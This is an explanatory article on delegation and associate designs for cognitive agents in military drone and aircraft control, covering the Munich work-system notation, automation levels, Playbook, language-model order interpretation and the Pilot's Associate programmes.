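# Delegation and associate designs for people working with cognitive agents in safety-critical control

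## What are delegation and associate designs, and where does the distinction come from?

Delegation and associate designs are two ways of building a cognitive agent into a system that a person operates. A cognitive agent is software that takes on perception, planning or decision-making that only the human in the system used to do. In a delegation design, the agent is a subordinate that carries out tasks the operator gives it. In an associate design, the agent works with the operator towards the same goal, monitors both the situation and the operator, and steps in without waiting for an instruction. Engineers developed the distinction for aircraft, mostly military ones, and most of the theory and experiments come from aviation.

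Suppose a pilot in a ground control station is operating one reconnaissance drone. The pilot has to photograph several buildings and vehicles, interpret the images as they arrive, answer the radio and keep the drone within its fuel and airspace limits. Midway through the flight, a report comes in of a previously unknown air-defence site on the drone's route. The pilot is studying an image and does not react.

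A delegate on board the drone flies the route the pilot gave it. It may send a warning, and the pilot may have told it beforehand how to respond to new threats, but in the strict form of the design it does not question a command. Unless the pilot sends a new command, it flies into range of the site. The design is strict so that the pilot can rely on the drone to do what the pilot ordered and nothing else.

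An associate in the ground station estimates how long the pilot would need to see the report, understand it and enter a new route, and compares that with the time left before the drone comes within range. If the pilot should have started by now but has not, the associate prompts the pilot, at first perhaps only with an alert that draws attention to the map. If the pilot is already entering a detour, the associate stays silent. The two agents can exist in the same system, and the drone still flies if the associate is switched off.

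### The work-system notation

Engineers readily call both of these agents "autonomous" or "intelligent", which hides the difference between them. Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's Institute of Flight Systems, which has built and tested both designs for many years, want to define what agents must do without these vague terms. Their notation, which took its present form in 2016, starts with the purpose of the work, before anyone has chosen a machine.

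A work process is the joint action of humans and machines toward a goal. It is started and defined by a work objective, or mission, which usually arrives as an order or instruction. The process takes in physical conditions, supplies such as fuel, and information from its environment, and its output changes that environment. For the drone pilot, the objective is the order to reconnoitre certain targets. The inputs include the weather, the fuel on board, the airspace rules and the report of the new air-defence site, and the output is a set of interpreted images.

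Work processes connect in two ways. One process can set the objective of another and monitor the results, as an airline's dispatch office does for a flight. Or processes can run side by side, each with its own objective, and affect one another through what they produce, as air traffic control and a flight do when they exchange requests and clearances. A designer has to decide early where one process stops, because that boundary determines who is part of the work system. An air traffic controller, for example, is outside the work system that flies an airliner, even though the controller can instruct it to turn around.

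The work system is the physical system that runs the process, and it contains two roles, worker and tool. A worker knows and understands the work objective, pursues it on its own initiative and breaks it down into tasks. Tools receive those tasks and act only when a worker tells them to, so the relationship between a worker and a tool is always hierarchical. Two workers can have a heterarchical relationship, in which they cooperate on the same objective and neither assigns tasks to the other. *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) allows heterarchical links among workers and also among tools, but never between a worker and a tool.

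In a delegation design, the agent is one of the tools, and the operator has a hierarchical link to it. In an associate design, the agent is on the worker side, and a heterarchical link joins it to the operator. The associate also has the worker's hierarchical link to the tools, so it can send the drone a command itself.

Neither definition depends on how sophisticated the agent is. A delegate that plans routes for a whole group of drones may contain far more complex software than an associate that watches one screen. An associate must understand the mission's overall goal as well as take initiative. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Operator/Pilot Assistance*, a summary of the institute's research, contrasts a car's lane-change assistant, which is a dedicated function, with a cognitive assistant, which directs its support towards that overall goal. In the drone example, software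 that does not know the objective cannot determine whether a detour that burns a third of the fuel is a mistake because two targets remain or a sound decision because the drone is on its way home.

### Why every work system needs a human worker

A work system in this notation has, by definition, at least one human worker. The argument is that tools do nothing until somebody gives them a task, so a collection of tools has no purpose and starts no work. Even a complex collection of tools is only a technical artefact until a worker uses it, which makes it part of a work system.

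This shows that a work system needs a worker, but not that the worker must be human, because an associate is also a worker and also pursues the objective on its own initiative. The human requirement rests on a further rule that only a human may set the work objective, and that an agent on the worker side may neither define nor question it. The Munich researchers had earlier used the word "autonomy" for a worker's power to set its own objective, and they reserved that power for humans on ethical and other grounds. The requirement is thus a choice about how such systems ought to be, with no technical proof behind it. For military systems, Heilemann and colleagues likewise write that ethical guidelines rule out fully autonomous operation and demand a human decision-maker on site.

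Under this rule, if the ground pilot launches the drone with a complete mission plan and it then loses its data link for an hour, the notation still treats the drone as a tool rather than a system on its own. The work system still includes the pilot whose plan the drone is executing. The tools also cannot contain a human or a complete work system. If the pilot directs a second drone through another pilot, the designer has to model two work processes, one above the other, with the second pilot as a worker in the lower one. How far the human's authority reaches when operator and agent disagree during the mission is a separate matter from who sets the objective.

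### Six configurations

Six example configurations show what the notation can express. The table lists who fills each role.

| Configuration | Workers | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two human operators | Conventional equipment | Two-pilot airliner crew |
| 2 | One operator | One agent, which controls conventional equipment | Single-pilot flight, or one highly automated drone |
| 3 | One operator | Several agents, each with its own vehicle | One person who tasks several drones individually |
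| 4 | One operator | Several agents that coordinate with one another, each with its own vehicle | One pilot who commands a team of drones |
| 5 | One operator and one agent | Conventional equipment | Pilot assistance or associate system |
| 6 | One operator and one agent | A second agent, which controls conventional equipment | Drone guidance with both a delegate and an associate |

The associate design is modelled on an airliner crew, although the crew includes no cognitive agent. The captain has the final say, but the first officer does not wait for an order before pointing out that the aircraft is descending too early. An associate design copies this arrangement, in which one party has the final say and the other helps without being given a task.

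In configuration 2, an agent takes over tasks that a second crew member would otherwise perform. Designers choose it to reduce the size of the crew or to increase the span of control, meaning the number of vehicles or processes one operator can manage at once. The drone in the example, without its associate, fits this configuration.

Configurations 3 and 4 both give one operator several vehicles but differ in who coordinates them. In configuration 3, a pilot with three drones would decide which one photographs which building and assign each its tasks. In configuration 4, the pilot could give the group one larger task and let the agents divide it up. Heilemann and colleagues describe earlier Munich work of the second kind, in which agents on board up to five vehicles negotiated who would do each part of a complex task. In trials with people in a fast-jet simulator, the high autonomy and complicated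 team behaviour generally weakened the operator's situation awareness and control. They also led to complacency, meaning that operators checked the automation too little because it was usually right.

Configuration 5 addresses problems like these. Delegation lowers the operator's taskload but does not protect the mission from the operator's errors. It can also lead to new errors, because people who only watch automation lose track of the situation and recover slowly when something goes wrong. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. An agent on the worker side is meant to catch wrong or missing commands while keeping the operator involved. Configuration 6 combines the two kinds of agent, as in the opening example, where the drone pilot has a delegate flying the aircraft and an associate in the control station.

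Heilemann and colleagues describe a further design beyond these six, in which the agents on board the drones were workers, so that a human pilot and four agents formed one team. They consider it the strongest form of human-agent teaming, but they report that the pilots found the agents' behaviour hard to understand. The design also shows that an agent's location does not determine its role, since software inside a drone can be a worker and software in the pilot's station can be a tool.

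### From supervisory control to cooperating agents

The delegation side of the distinction is older and comes from work on underwater vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could operate remote underwater vehicles and their manipulators with a computer's help. Divers were reaching the limits of depth and safety, and nobody could yet build a robot that could do one-off underwater jobs unaided. The solution was supervisory control, in which a machine with sensors, actuators and a computer makes its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or gives it new instructions.

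One example is SUPERMAN, a manipulator system that T. L. Brooks was developing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at about that time. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed it on the nut, recorded the position and a half-turn, and then added a test in which the arm pulled outwards and measured the force. If the resistance exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm went back, let go and turned again. Otherwise, the program ended and the operator regained control. The operator could also seize the control stick or press a stop button at any moment. The computer was a tool because it only tested whether the nut had come free, while the operator decided whether to remove it.

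The MIT researchers also considered other roles for the computer. It could extend the operator's abilities, relieve the operator of work, replace the operator on some task, or serve as a backup, ready to take over in case of failure. The backup role resembles an associate, but to fill it in a cockpit, a computer has to recognise that the operator is failing, which requires some model of what the operator is trying to do. Associate programmes of the 1980s, including the American Pilot's Associate, took up the idea of such an electronic crew member for combat aircraft.

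In Germany, Reiner Onken and his colleagues pursued the same idea under the name of cognitive cooperation. During the 1990s they worked on inferring a pilot's intentions and errors from the pilot's actions, and they built a military version of their cockpit assistant, the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft, which reached simulator trials by 1998 and flight trials by 2000. Schulte, Meitinger and Onken (2009) set out the argument behind the work in *Human factors in the guidance of uninhabited vehicles*. Conventional automation supports the human in well-defined sub-tasks, while the human alone supervises and makes decisions. If designers also give the automation full knowledge of the work objective, it can help to supervise and decide. It can then also pursue cooperative goals, such as making sure that someone covers every task, no two team members do the same one, and no one is overloaded.

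The same article joined this line of research to the older one. Machines with human-like abilities to solve problems and make decisions could assist the operator or act as semi-autonomous agents in charge of particular supporting tasks. Schulte, Meitinger and Onken called these two roles "dual-mode cognitive automation". A year later, Onken and Schulte (2010) gave the idea its full treatment in *System-Ergonomic Design of Cognitive Automation*, a book of guidelines for designers of work systems. The 2016 notation then recast the two modes as design patterns. Schulte and Donath (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, built a top-down design procedure around that notation to arrive at the requirements for the agent. The procedure is meant mainly for military systems that combine manned and unmanned vehicles. Other researchers have taken up patterns too. Van Tuijn et al. describe Team Design Patterns,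 which van Diggelen and colleagues developed as diagrams of roles, responsibilities and coordination in teams of humans and agents.

### Design patterns and levels of automation

The idea of a design pattern comes from architecture. In the 1970s, Christopher Alexander proposed that builders keep meeting the same problems and finding related solutions, and that a catalogue could record both together. For instance, people want a room to be sunny but not overheat, and they can solve this with deep eaves, blinds, tinted glass or windows on another wall. The pattern consists of the recurring problem, including the conflicting wishes, and the core that its solutions share. Software engineers adopted the idea in the 1990s and gave each pattern a name, a problem, a solution and a list of consequences.

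Described this way, delegation and associate designs address different problems. Delegation is for people who want to reach a goal, and have some say in how, without doing all the work or having all the skills themselves. Handing over work makes the outcome less predictable to them, and keeping it predictable takes effort, so every delegation design has to trade predictability against effort. One way to adjust that trade-off is through how the operator words a task. Associate designs are for operators who may give a wrong command or fail to give a necessary one, but who would learn to stop paying attention if a machine instantly corrected every slip. A better delegate does not solve this second problem, because it would carry out a mistaken order as competently as a sound one.

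Many engineers would instead describe automation by its level, meaning how much of a given task the machine does and how much consent it needs. The best-known scale, which goes back to Sheridan and Verplank, has ten steps. At the bottom, the human does everything. Further up, the computer offers options, then recommends one, then carries it out if the human agrees. Above that, it acts unless the human objects in time, and at the top it acts alone and decides whether to tell anyone. Human-factors engineers call it management by consent when the machine waits for approval, and management by exception when it goes ahead unless someone stops it.

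A single level on the scale cannot distinguish a delegate from an associate. The drone pilot might see a proposed detour around the air-defence site on the screen, with a button to accept it. A delegate may have produced it because the pilot asked for a way round, or an associate may have offered it to prompt a reaction because the pilot had not noticed the site. Both systems are at the same level, since each recommends and waits for consent, but only the associate would have made the proposal without being asked. The associate may also do nothing for twenty minutes, then alert the pilot, then suggest an action, and act itself as a last resort. It can therefore pass through most of the scale in one flight and still be an associate.

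A finer scale came in 2000, when Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers assign a separate level of automation to each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Such scales describe how a supervisor and a subordinate divide a task, and a designer who has chosen delegation still needs them to settle, function by function, when the drone must ask before acting. They describe an associate only partly. A high level of analysis with a low level of action fits an associate, but it also fits a sensor-processing tool that reports to the pilot on request, and it leaves out that the associate also analyses the pilot.

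The notation is hard to apply to agents that do several things. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, built to aid the two pilots of an attack and scout helicopter, knew the mission and tracked what the pilots intended, so it qualifies as a worker. On enemy contact, it judged whether the pilots needed and wanted to react, had simpler tools search the terrain for places to hide, and decided whether to display the results. Yet its relationship with the pilots was mostly supervisory control, with some cooperation. Heilemann and colleagues deliberately combined the two relationships in their planner agent, which turns a pilot's orders into plans for a group of drones. The agent has a hierarchical link to the pilot for taking orders and a heterarchical link for helping with the planning unasked. An agent can therefore be a delegate for one function and an associate for another, and a designer who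 mixes the two has to decide for each function whether the agent may begin without an order.

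## How does an operator delegate a task to an agent?

The pilot in the drone example needs pictures of a warehouse. With conventional automation, the pilot would type in a list of waypoints, set the autopilot to follow them and steer the camera by hand. With a delegate on board, the pilot selects the warehouse on a map and chooses "reconnoitre" from a menu. According to Dudek and Schulte's *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, such an order always needs an action and a target. It also needs a criterion for success, which often follows from the action, and it can include constraints such as a deadline or a camera angle. The delegate chooses whatever the pilot leaves open. Someone also has to decide which vehicle does the task and when, which is easy with one drone but much harder with five.

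The delegate checks whether the order is feasible and can suggest a change if it is not. It then breaks the task into subtasks. One reconnaissance agent from the Munich institute does this with stored recipes, a method engineers call hierarchical task network planning. Its recipe for reconnaissance has two subtasks, calculating possible routes and selecting one. If the agent finds three routes, it makes three copies of the plan and moves a virtual drone along each. It discards any plan that destroys the drone or requires something physically impossible, and gives a plan a worse score if the virtual drone comes too close to a known threat. It keeps working on whichever plan has the best score so far until every remaining step is one the drone's flight management system can perform, such as flying a given route.

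The pilot can inspect the plan before starting it. During the flight, the agent keeps simulating the rest of the plan, so if a new air-defence site appears, the simulated drone enters its range before the real one does. The agent then displays a warning with the cause and the time left, and if it can solve the problem, it also offers a button for a new plan. It can route the drone around the site, but only the pilot can release the camera after taking manual control of it. After the task, according to Dudek and Schulte, the pilot most needs to know whether it succeeded, and may also benefit from a summary of the resources used.

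Five German officers tried this agent with one simulated drone after about 45 minutes of training. They took 17 seconds on average to plan a mission, which the drone flew in 54 seconds. They completed all the reconnaissance but made 0.74 mistakes per mission, mostly by flying the drone into no-fly zones or close enough for the enemy to detect it. The trial had no comparison group and its missions were very short, so it shows that officers can learn the interface quickly, but not that the interface is better than another.

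### Four ways to word an order

Choosing an action and a target is only one way to instruct a delegate. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five methods that a supervisor can combine, and defines what the subordinate must do in response to each. It counts things to avoid and things to include as separate methods, while the table treats both as constraints.

| Method | Order to the drone | What the delegate must do |
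|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get a picture that shows how many lorries are at the warehouse." | Achieve the goal by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| Plan | "Follow the railway to the warehouse, circle it once at 800 metres and come back the same way." | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Constraints | "Stay west of the motorway, and use the infrared camera." | Avoid what the order rules out and include what it stipulates, or report that it cannot |
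| Values | "The warehouse matters most, then the bridge. Saving fuel matters more than the smaller buildings." | Choose the option that scores best |

The choice of method matters most when something unexpected happens. If low cloud hides the warehouse, the goal order requires the delegate to look for another way to get the picture, perhaps by descending, and it has failed if it returns with a photograph of cloud. A delegate following the plan order circles once at 800 metres, photographs the cloud and flies home, and has done what the pilot asked. A plan makes the drone easier to predict but less able to handle surprises. Constraints usually accompany a goal or a plan and limit how the delegate may carry it out.

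A supervisor can delegate by stating values when they cannot say in advance what should happen. Miller calls a set of these values a policy, and each rule in it assigns a number to a state of affairs. He and his colleagues built a system that used policies to allocate radio bandwidth on a battlefield. For example, a commander could give all requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but raise it to 0.8 for requests from one reconnaissance task. Software then used the numbers to decide which requests to serve first. Commanders higher up could also set policies and choose how these combined with a subordinate's, for example as a ceiling or a weighted average.

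Unlike a constraint, a policy lets the delegate trade one thing against another. Suppose the pilot gives a picture of the warehouse 0.8 points and pictures of two smaller buildings 0.3 each, and subtracts 1 point for entering the range of an air-defence site. A detour that reaches only the warehouse scores 0.8. The direct route past all three buildings scores 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.4, so the drone takes the detour. If the pilot had given the smaller buildings 0.6 each, the direct route would have scored 1.0, and the drone would have flown into range. A pilot who never wants the drone to enter that range needs to include a constraint in the order.

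### How much to hand over

Two orders with the same wording can hand over very different amounts of work and authority. They can differ in task span, which is the number and variety of functions in the task, and in autonomy level, which is how far the delegate can go without asking. These can vary independently. A pilot might hand over the reconnaissance of a whole town but insist on approving every leg of the flight, or hand over only the pointing of the camera and never check it. One narrow task of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was to draft a report to headquarters after contact with the enemy. The system usually showed the crew the draft before sending it, but the crew could authorise it before the mission to send reports by itself when they were busy. In IMPACT, an American project in which a few people control several teams of vehicles, users set such permissions in "working agreements"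 that limit how far the software can assign tasks on its own.

How the operator works with a delegate also depends on which stage of information processing is delegated. A delegate that only analyses images or recommends a route has to exchange more information with the operator than one that carries out an action the operator has specified. If the delegate also makes the decision, the operator has to follow the earlier stages closely to avoid the out-of-the-loop problem.

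Separation is the gap in time or distance between the order and the work. A vague order does little harm when the drone is overhead, because the pilot can correct it at once, but the pilot has reason to be more specific if the drone will arrive in two hours. Over very long gaps, the pilot may know too little about future conditions to give detailed instructions and may do better to give values instead. The amount of detail should therefore rise and then fall as separation grows, though this is a hypothesis, not a measured result.

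Connectivity is whether the delegate can count on staying in contact. A drone that needs continuous instructions has to stop or enter a safe mode when the link fails, while one with a backup plan or a general policy can continue. *Variable Automationsgrade in der UAV-Missionsführung* (Rudnick, 2024), a German dissertation on varying the degree of automation in drone missions, describes a 2016 case from Belgium. A test drone briefly lost its link after take-off and went into an emergency mode, which the operators could not cancel when contact returned. Because of a second fault, it also did not fly to its emergency landing point. It flew about 110 nautical miles to the south-west, ran out of fuel and crashed in a field in northern France.

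Miller and Parasuraman (2007) argue in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that the operator and delegate need a shared model of the work that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. The operator can then delegate at any level. Miller and Parasuraman also argue that for the operator and tools together to reach a given level of competence, the operator has to accept some mixture of workload and unpredictability, and reducing one increases the other.

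Suppose the pilot has six buildings to photograph. If the pilot assigns one large task, "reconnoitre the compound", the delegate chooses the sequence. The pilot can spend ten minutes on the images but may not know where the drone will be if headquarters needs it elsewhere. If the pilot assigns six small tasks, the pilot knows which building comes next but must stop working on the images to issue each order, and the drone may have to wait if an order comes late. Neither choice guarantees a better result, because the delegate may find a shorter route, while the pilot may know that one building is worth photographing only before the lorries leave.

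Better design can sometimes reduce both workload and unpredictability. If the delegate displays its route as soon as it has planned the large task, the pilot can see where the drone will go without arranging the six visits. The pilot still has to look at the route, so some workload remains.

### Calling a play

Playbook is an interface built on such a shared task model. The name comes from sport, where a coach calls a play and trained players work out the details on the field. Miller describes a prototype that he and his colleagues developed with Honeywell Laboratories for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. It offered three plays. An operator who chose "airfield denial" had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The task model already contained the rest of the outline, in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out, perhaps striking air defences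 before or during the attack.

The operator could then press "Finish Plan" and leave the remaining choices to an automated planner. As few as five selections could produce a workable plan for several aircraft. An operator who wanted more control could open the play and decide whether the aircraft should fly in formation, which aircraft should take part and what route they should follow. The operator could still hand the unfinished plan to the planner at any point. If the operator asked for something impossible, such as a target beyond the aircraft's range, the planner had to report that no plan would work.

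Calling a play is fast because the play contains a lot of agreed detail, but that detail also limits it. The prototype did not yet let operators create their own top-level plays. Calling plays during a flight was also a problem, because a play that begins with take-off has to drop that step or mark it as done if the aircraft is already circling. Miller also warns that a poorly trained subordinate can create more work than it saves. When he wrote, his team had not yet run rigorous trials with people to test whether Playbook improved performance.

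*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) provided early evidence from people using a simple delegation interface. In three experiments, participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an opponent with the same number of robots. They could control the robots with automated plays, by setting waypoints, or both. The researchers concluded that the interface helped people supervise a team of robots. Capture the flag shares some features with a military mission, including an opponent who reacts, but the worst consequence of calling the wrong play is losing the game.

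### Changing a subtask without losing the task

The Munich researchers use a similar method, which they call task-based guidance, partly because of their experience with waypoints. Brüggenwirth, Strenzke and colleagues report that guiding several drones by waypoint from a simulated helicopter caused severe problems, and they contrast this with guidance by abstract tasks. But an operator who can give only large tasks cannot fix the plan when the delegate plans one badly. For instance, the pilot may want the drone to approach the warehouse from behind a hill for a reason the planning software does not take into account.

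Giving the operator free access to every function also carries a risk. Low-level access lets people correct the automation, but it also lets them enter values that nothing checks. Rudnick cites a 1999 accident in which a Global Hawk reconnaissance drone, taxiing automatically, ran off its path after reaching a taxi speed of 155 knots that someone had programmed by mistake.

In Rudnick's design for scalable autonomy, the operator can reach low-level functions only through a task. For example, a pilot orders reconnaissance of a warehouse, and the delegate builds a plan. The pilot can then open the plan, find the subtask for the route and move a waypoint behind a hill. Because the delegate still has the original task, it can check the new route against that task and go on to take the pictures. If the pilot had entered the waypoint directly into the autopilot, the software would have had no record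 of its purpose and could not have done either.

*Experimental Evaluation of a Scalable Autonomy Concept for Cognitive Agents Aboard Reconnaissance UAVs* (Rudnick and Schulte, 2017) compares three versions of an operator's access to low-level functions. One version blocked access, another allowed it freely, and the third allowed it only inside a task. German military personnel flew reconnaissance missions with a small drone, both in simulation and in real flight. Rudnick and Schulte measured how many objectives the participants achieved, and assessed their workload with questionnaires and a secondary task. The versions with low-level access improved mission performance significantly. Workload stayed at a normal level, and the participants' own ratings of it fell slightly.

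These results support giving operators access but do not settle whether that access should go through a task. Rudnick studied that question in a dissertation using a real reconnaissance drone, and concluded that guided access contributes to better mission performance, mainly because of greater flexibility and the system's help in avoiding errors. Free access is also flexible, so the case for guided access depends largely on preventing errors.

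### One vehicle, a team or a swarm

An operator of several drones can give each drone its own order, called a vehicle task, or give the group a single order, called a team task, such as finding and attacking a protected target.

Members of a swarm, which may number more than ten, do not plan together as a team would. Each follows simple rules about its neighbours, such as how close to stay and how fast to move, and the group's behaviour emerges from these reactions. Earlier research found that swarms performed worse when people intervened in these rules directly. Heilemann and colleagues therefore put an agent, called a swarm avatar, between the pilot and the swarm. The pilot gives the avatar a task, such as searching an area, and the avatar translates it into settings for the rules. The swarm then appears to the pilot as one more team member, however many drones it contains.

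Gangl (2015), in *Kooperative Führung mehrerer unbemannter Luftfahrzeuge aus einem einsitzigen Kampfflugzeug*, tested orders given to a team as a whole. German Air Force pilots in a single-seat fighter simulator flew a ground-attack mission with several unmanned combat aircraft. Each pilot gave the unmanned aircraft a mission order and specified the roles of the manned and unmanned aircraft. The unmanned aircraft then divided the tasks among themselves, while an assistant system in the cockpit helped the pilot coordinate with them. Gangl found that one pilot could manage the team and attributed this mainly to the high level of automation. But the pilots did not need so much automation in every phase of the mission, and at times they had too little to do. Gangl called for research into automation levels that can vary during a flight.

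Heilemann and colleagues later gave pilots that choice with a planner agent that accepts tasks at four levels of detail. The pilot can assign a task to the whole team and leave the rest to the planner, choose the vehicle, choose the task's place in that vehicle's list, or set the exact starting time. The planner then adjusts the other tasks. For example, if a new task delays an attack, the planner also moves the damage assessment that has to follow it.

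They evaluated this with eight experienced German Air Force pilots, four who flew the Eurofighter and four who flew the Tornado. In a fighter simulator with three unmanned combat aircraft, each pilot flew two missions with the planner and two arranging the tasks by hand. New targets and air-defence sites appeared during the flights. Delegating a task was 0.9 seconds faster on average with the planner (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.62), a small effect. The researchers had first removed every delegation that took more than 20 seconds, and far more of these came from manual planning, so the comparison probably understates the planner's advantage. However, they also treated more than 400 delegations by eight pilots as if they were independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

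The planner helped more when other tasks depended on the new one, because most of the long delays in manual planning occurred in those cases. Pilots also noticed and corrected planning errors faster with the planner, which flagged the conflict. They took about 20 seconds per error, compared with about 180 seconds when planning by hand. However, they made only three errors by hand and two with the planner, which is too few for a statistical test.

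The pilots' choices also show the trade-off between workload and unpredictability. When a situation needed several aircraft, they used a team task 81% of the time, which was 9.5 seconds faster on average than assigning the vehicle tasks one by one. The planner distributed 105 vehicle tasks this way, and the pilots later moved nine to another aircraft. The planner had given all nine to the pilot's own fighter, and the three pilots concerned did not want to do them. For single-vehicle tasks, however, the pilots mostly preferred to choose the task's place in the list themselves, which suggests they were not under enough pressure to give up that control.

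In a second experiment, the same pilots each flew six full missions at three levels of difficulty, with different combinations of drones and swarms. They completed all the missions, and none of them reported feeling overwhelmed. Delegating and monitoring took similar effort with and without a swarm. But the conditions were favourable, and Heilemann and colleagues want later studies to include planner and drone failures. They also acknowledge that delegation may take too long when a threat leaves very little time.

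### Language models as interpreters of orders

Menus and timelines limit the operator to orders that a designer has foreseen. In *Enabling Dynamic Delegation Interactions with Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Miller, Draper and colleagues (2013) wanted to give pilots the flexibility they would have with trained human subordinates, but had to do so without software that understood ordinary language. With language models, operators can now speak or type orders in their own words. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (2025), a study of how drone systems use these models, found that about 34% of the papers it covered used them to turn a user's words into structured tasks. About 39% used them to reason about and plan a single drone's task, and some did both.

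Designs differ in how much they leave to the language model. *Large Language Models to Enhance Multi-task Drone Operations in Simulated Environments* (Feng, Snoussi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to translate an order directly into program code for a simulated drone. *Chat with UAV* (2025) gives its system less freedom, fitting the request into fixed task categories, building a plan from a library of behaviours and then producing instructions from a second library. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) uses a language model to interpret the order and separate components to plan the route and the flight path. The last two designs resemble Playbook with a new way of calling the play, since the set of possible actions stays fixed.

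A fixed set of actions helps only if the model keeps to it. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) tested several models that were supposed to answer only with "Move" or "Turn" commands. A DeepSeek model kept adding reasoning or producing erratic answers, which made its commands invalid. Across the models, missions succeeded more often when a larger share of commands was valid. There were too few trials to rank the other models reliably.

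Valid commands can still be wrong. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They generated spoken orders with a speech synthesiser in 11 regional accents, with and without background noise. Speech-recognition software transcribed each order, and a small language model on a local computer converted the text into one of 13 actions and a target, which could be a drone, a team or all the drones. Some orders left out the target, as a busy operator might by mistake. The researchers also tested a version of the model with rules for correcting words that sound alike, such as "too" for "two" or "read" for "red".

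| Audio | Sound-alike correction | Action correct | Target correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | 84.8% | 57.4% | 50.6% |
| Clean | Yes | 91.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% |
| Noisy | No | 76.0% | 51.3% | 42.5% |
| Noisy | Yes | 84.6% | 70.4% | 62.9% |

Even with clean audio and correction, the system misread the action or the target in about 30% of orders, and noise raised this to 37%. It misread the target more often than the action, so an order to inspect a building can reach the wrong drone. The test involved no human operators and only one small model. A larger model might make fewer mistakes, but Ameri and colleagues argue that models in the cloud respond too slowly to control a swarm.

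Ameri and colleagues' design uses confidence scores to catch misread orders before a drone acts on them. The model scores its confidence in each interpretation and lowers the score by at least 0.1 if it has corrected a word. The system carries out an order with a high score, asks the operator to confirm one with a middling score and requests a repeat when the score is low. Critical orders, such as aborting the mission, need confirmation whatever the score. Because the model judges its own confidence, the system will still carry out a non-critical order in which the model has confidently mistaken one drone for another. A higher threshold would catch more of these mistakes but would also make the operator confirm more correct orders, and Ameri and colleagues note that constant prompts make a system unusable.

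## How does an associate decide when and how to step in?

Unlike a delegate, which starts work when it receives an order, an associate has to decide for itself when to act. Alerting the operator to every possible problem would be distracting, but if the associate waits too long, the drone may already be within range of the air-defence site. To time its help well, the associate has to estimate what will go wrong and when, what the operator has already noticed, and what the operator intends to do.

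### The first associates

The US Air Force's Pilot's Associate, an electronic assistant for single-seat fighters, was one of the first large attempts to build an associate. It began in February 1986 as a demonstration project for the Strategic Computing Initiative of DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to Miller and Dorneich (2006), in *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each received about $40 million to develop a version, and both teams had demonstrated a full simulated mission by 1991.

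*The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes the design as a network of cooperating expert systems, programs that reason with knowledge taken from human specialists. Banks and Lizza (1991) list five parts in *Pilot's Associate*. One assessor interprets the outside world, and another checks the aircraft's systems. A tactics planner responds to immediate threats, while a mission planner works out how those threats affect the plan the pilot received before take-off. The fifth part is the interface with the pilot. If a missile site appeared ahead, the first assessor would identify it, the tactics planner would look for a way to evade it, and the mission planner would check whether the aircraft could still reach its target.

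These parts can produce good advice, but the pilot may not want it at that moment, so the system also had to infer the pilot's intentions. It did this by logical deduction from the mission plan and the aircraft's capabilities. According to Miller and Dorneich, the designers chose the name "associate" over "drone", "assistant" and "coach" because they wanted a machine that could start actions itself, and even interrupt the pilot, in pursuit of a shared goal. In practice, pilots usually authorised these actions on the ground before the mission. Miller and Dorneich recall that pilots often refused to use associates in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override them.

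The US Army's five-year, $80 million Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate programme had a separate component for inferring the crew's intentions, called the Crew Intent Estimator. Miller (1999) describes it in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*. Before take-off, the developers built a network of the tasks in the mission plan, with alternative ways of doing each one. During the flight, the estimator compared the pilots' actions and outside events with this network to work out which tasks were under way.

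Suppose soldiers on the ground start firing rifles at the helicopter. Its sensors cannot detect small-arms fire, but the pilot swerves, turns a weapon towards the ground and makes a radio call. The estimator matches this pattern to "actions on contact", the crew's procedure for an unexpected encounter with the enemy. The cockpit displays then change to suit the new task. The map zooms in on the area around the helicopter, threat symbols replace navigation symbols, and pop-up windows move so they cover nothing important.

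The pilots could see and correct what the estimator inferred. Four small buttons on each instrument panel showed the current mission phase and the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the associate. If the system had switched to "actions on contact" while the crew meant to fly on, either pilot could press a button and enter the right task.

### What pilots said about the rotorcraft system

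Four two-person crews tested the rotorcraft system in a Boeing simulator in early 1998. The pilots first trained for an average of 10.8 hours in the simulator and 13.9 hours in the classroom. Each crew then flew 14 short tests and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, half with the associate and half without. The helicopter had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment in both conditions, so the comparison measures what the associate added to that equipment.

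The pilots rated their workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which covers the demands of a task, the effort it took and how well they did. Their workload ratings averaged 46 points with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. Their ratings of their own performance on this questionnaire did not differ significantly. On separate questions about particular kinds of mission, such as reconnaissance, they rated themselves more effective with the associate by just over half a point on a five-point scale.

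The pilots also rated how well the system recognised their intentions. They said that it "frequently" switched to "actions on contact" when it should have (4.15 out of 5), but that it also switched between "seldom" and "now and then" when they intended to continue past the threat (2.40 out of 5). Miller lists deliberate attacks as a case the system needed to handle better, presumably because a crew that attacks on purpose makes many of the same movements as one that has been surprised.

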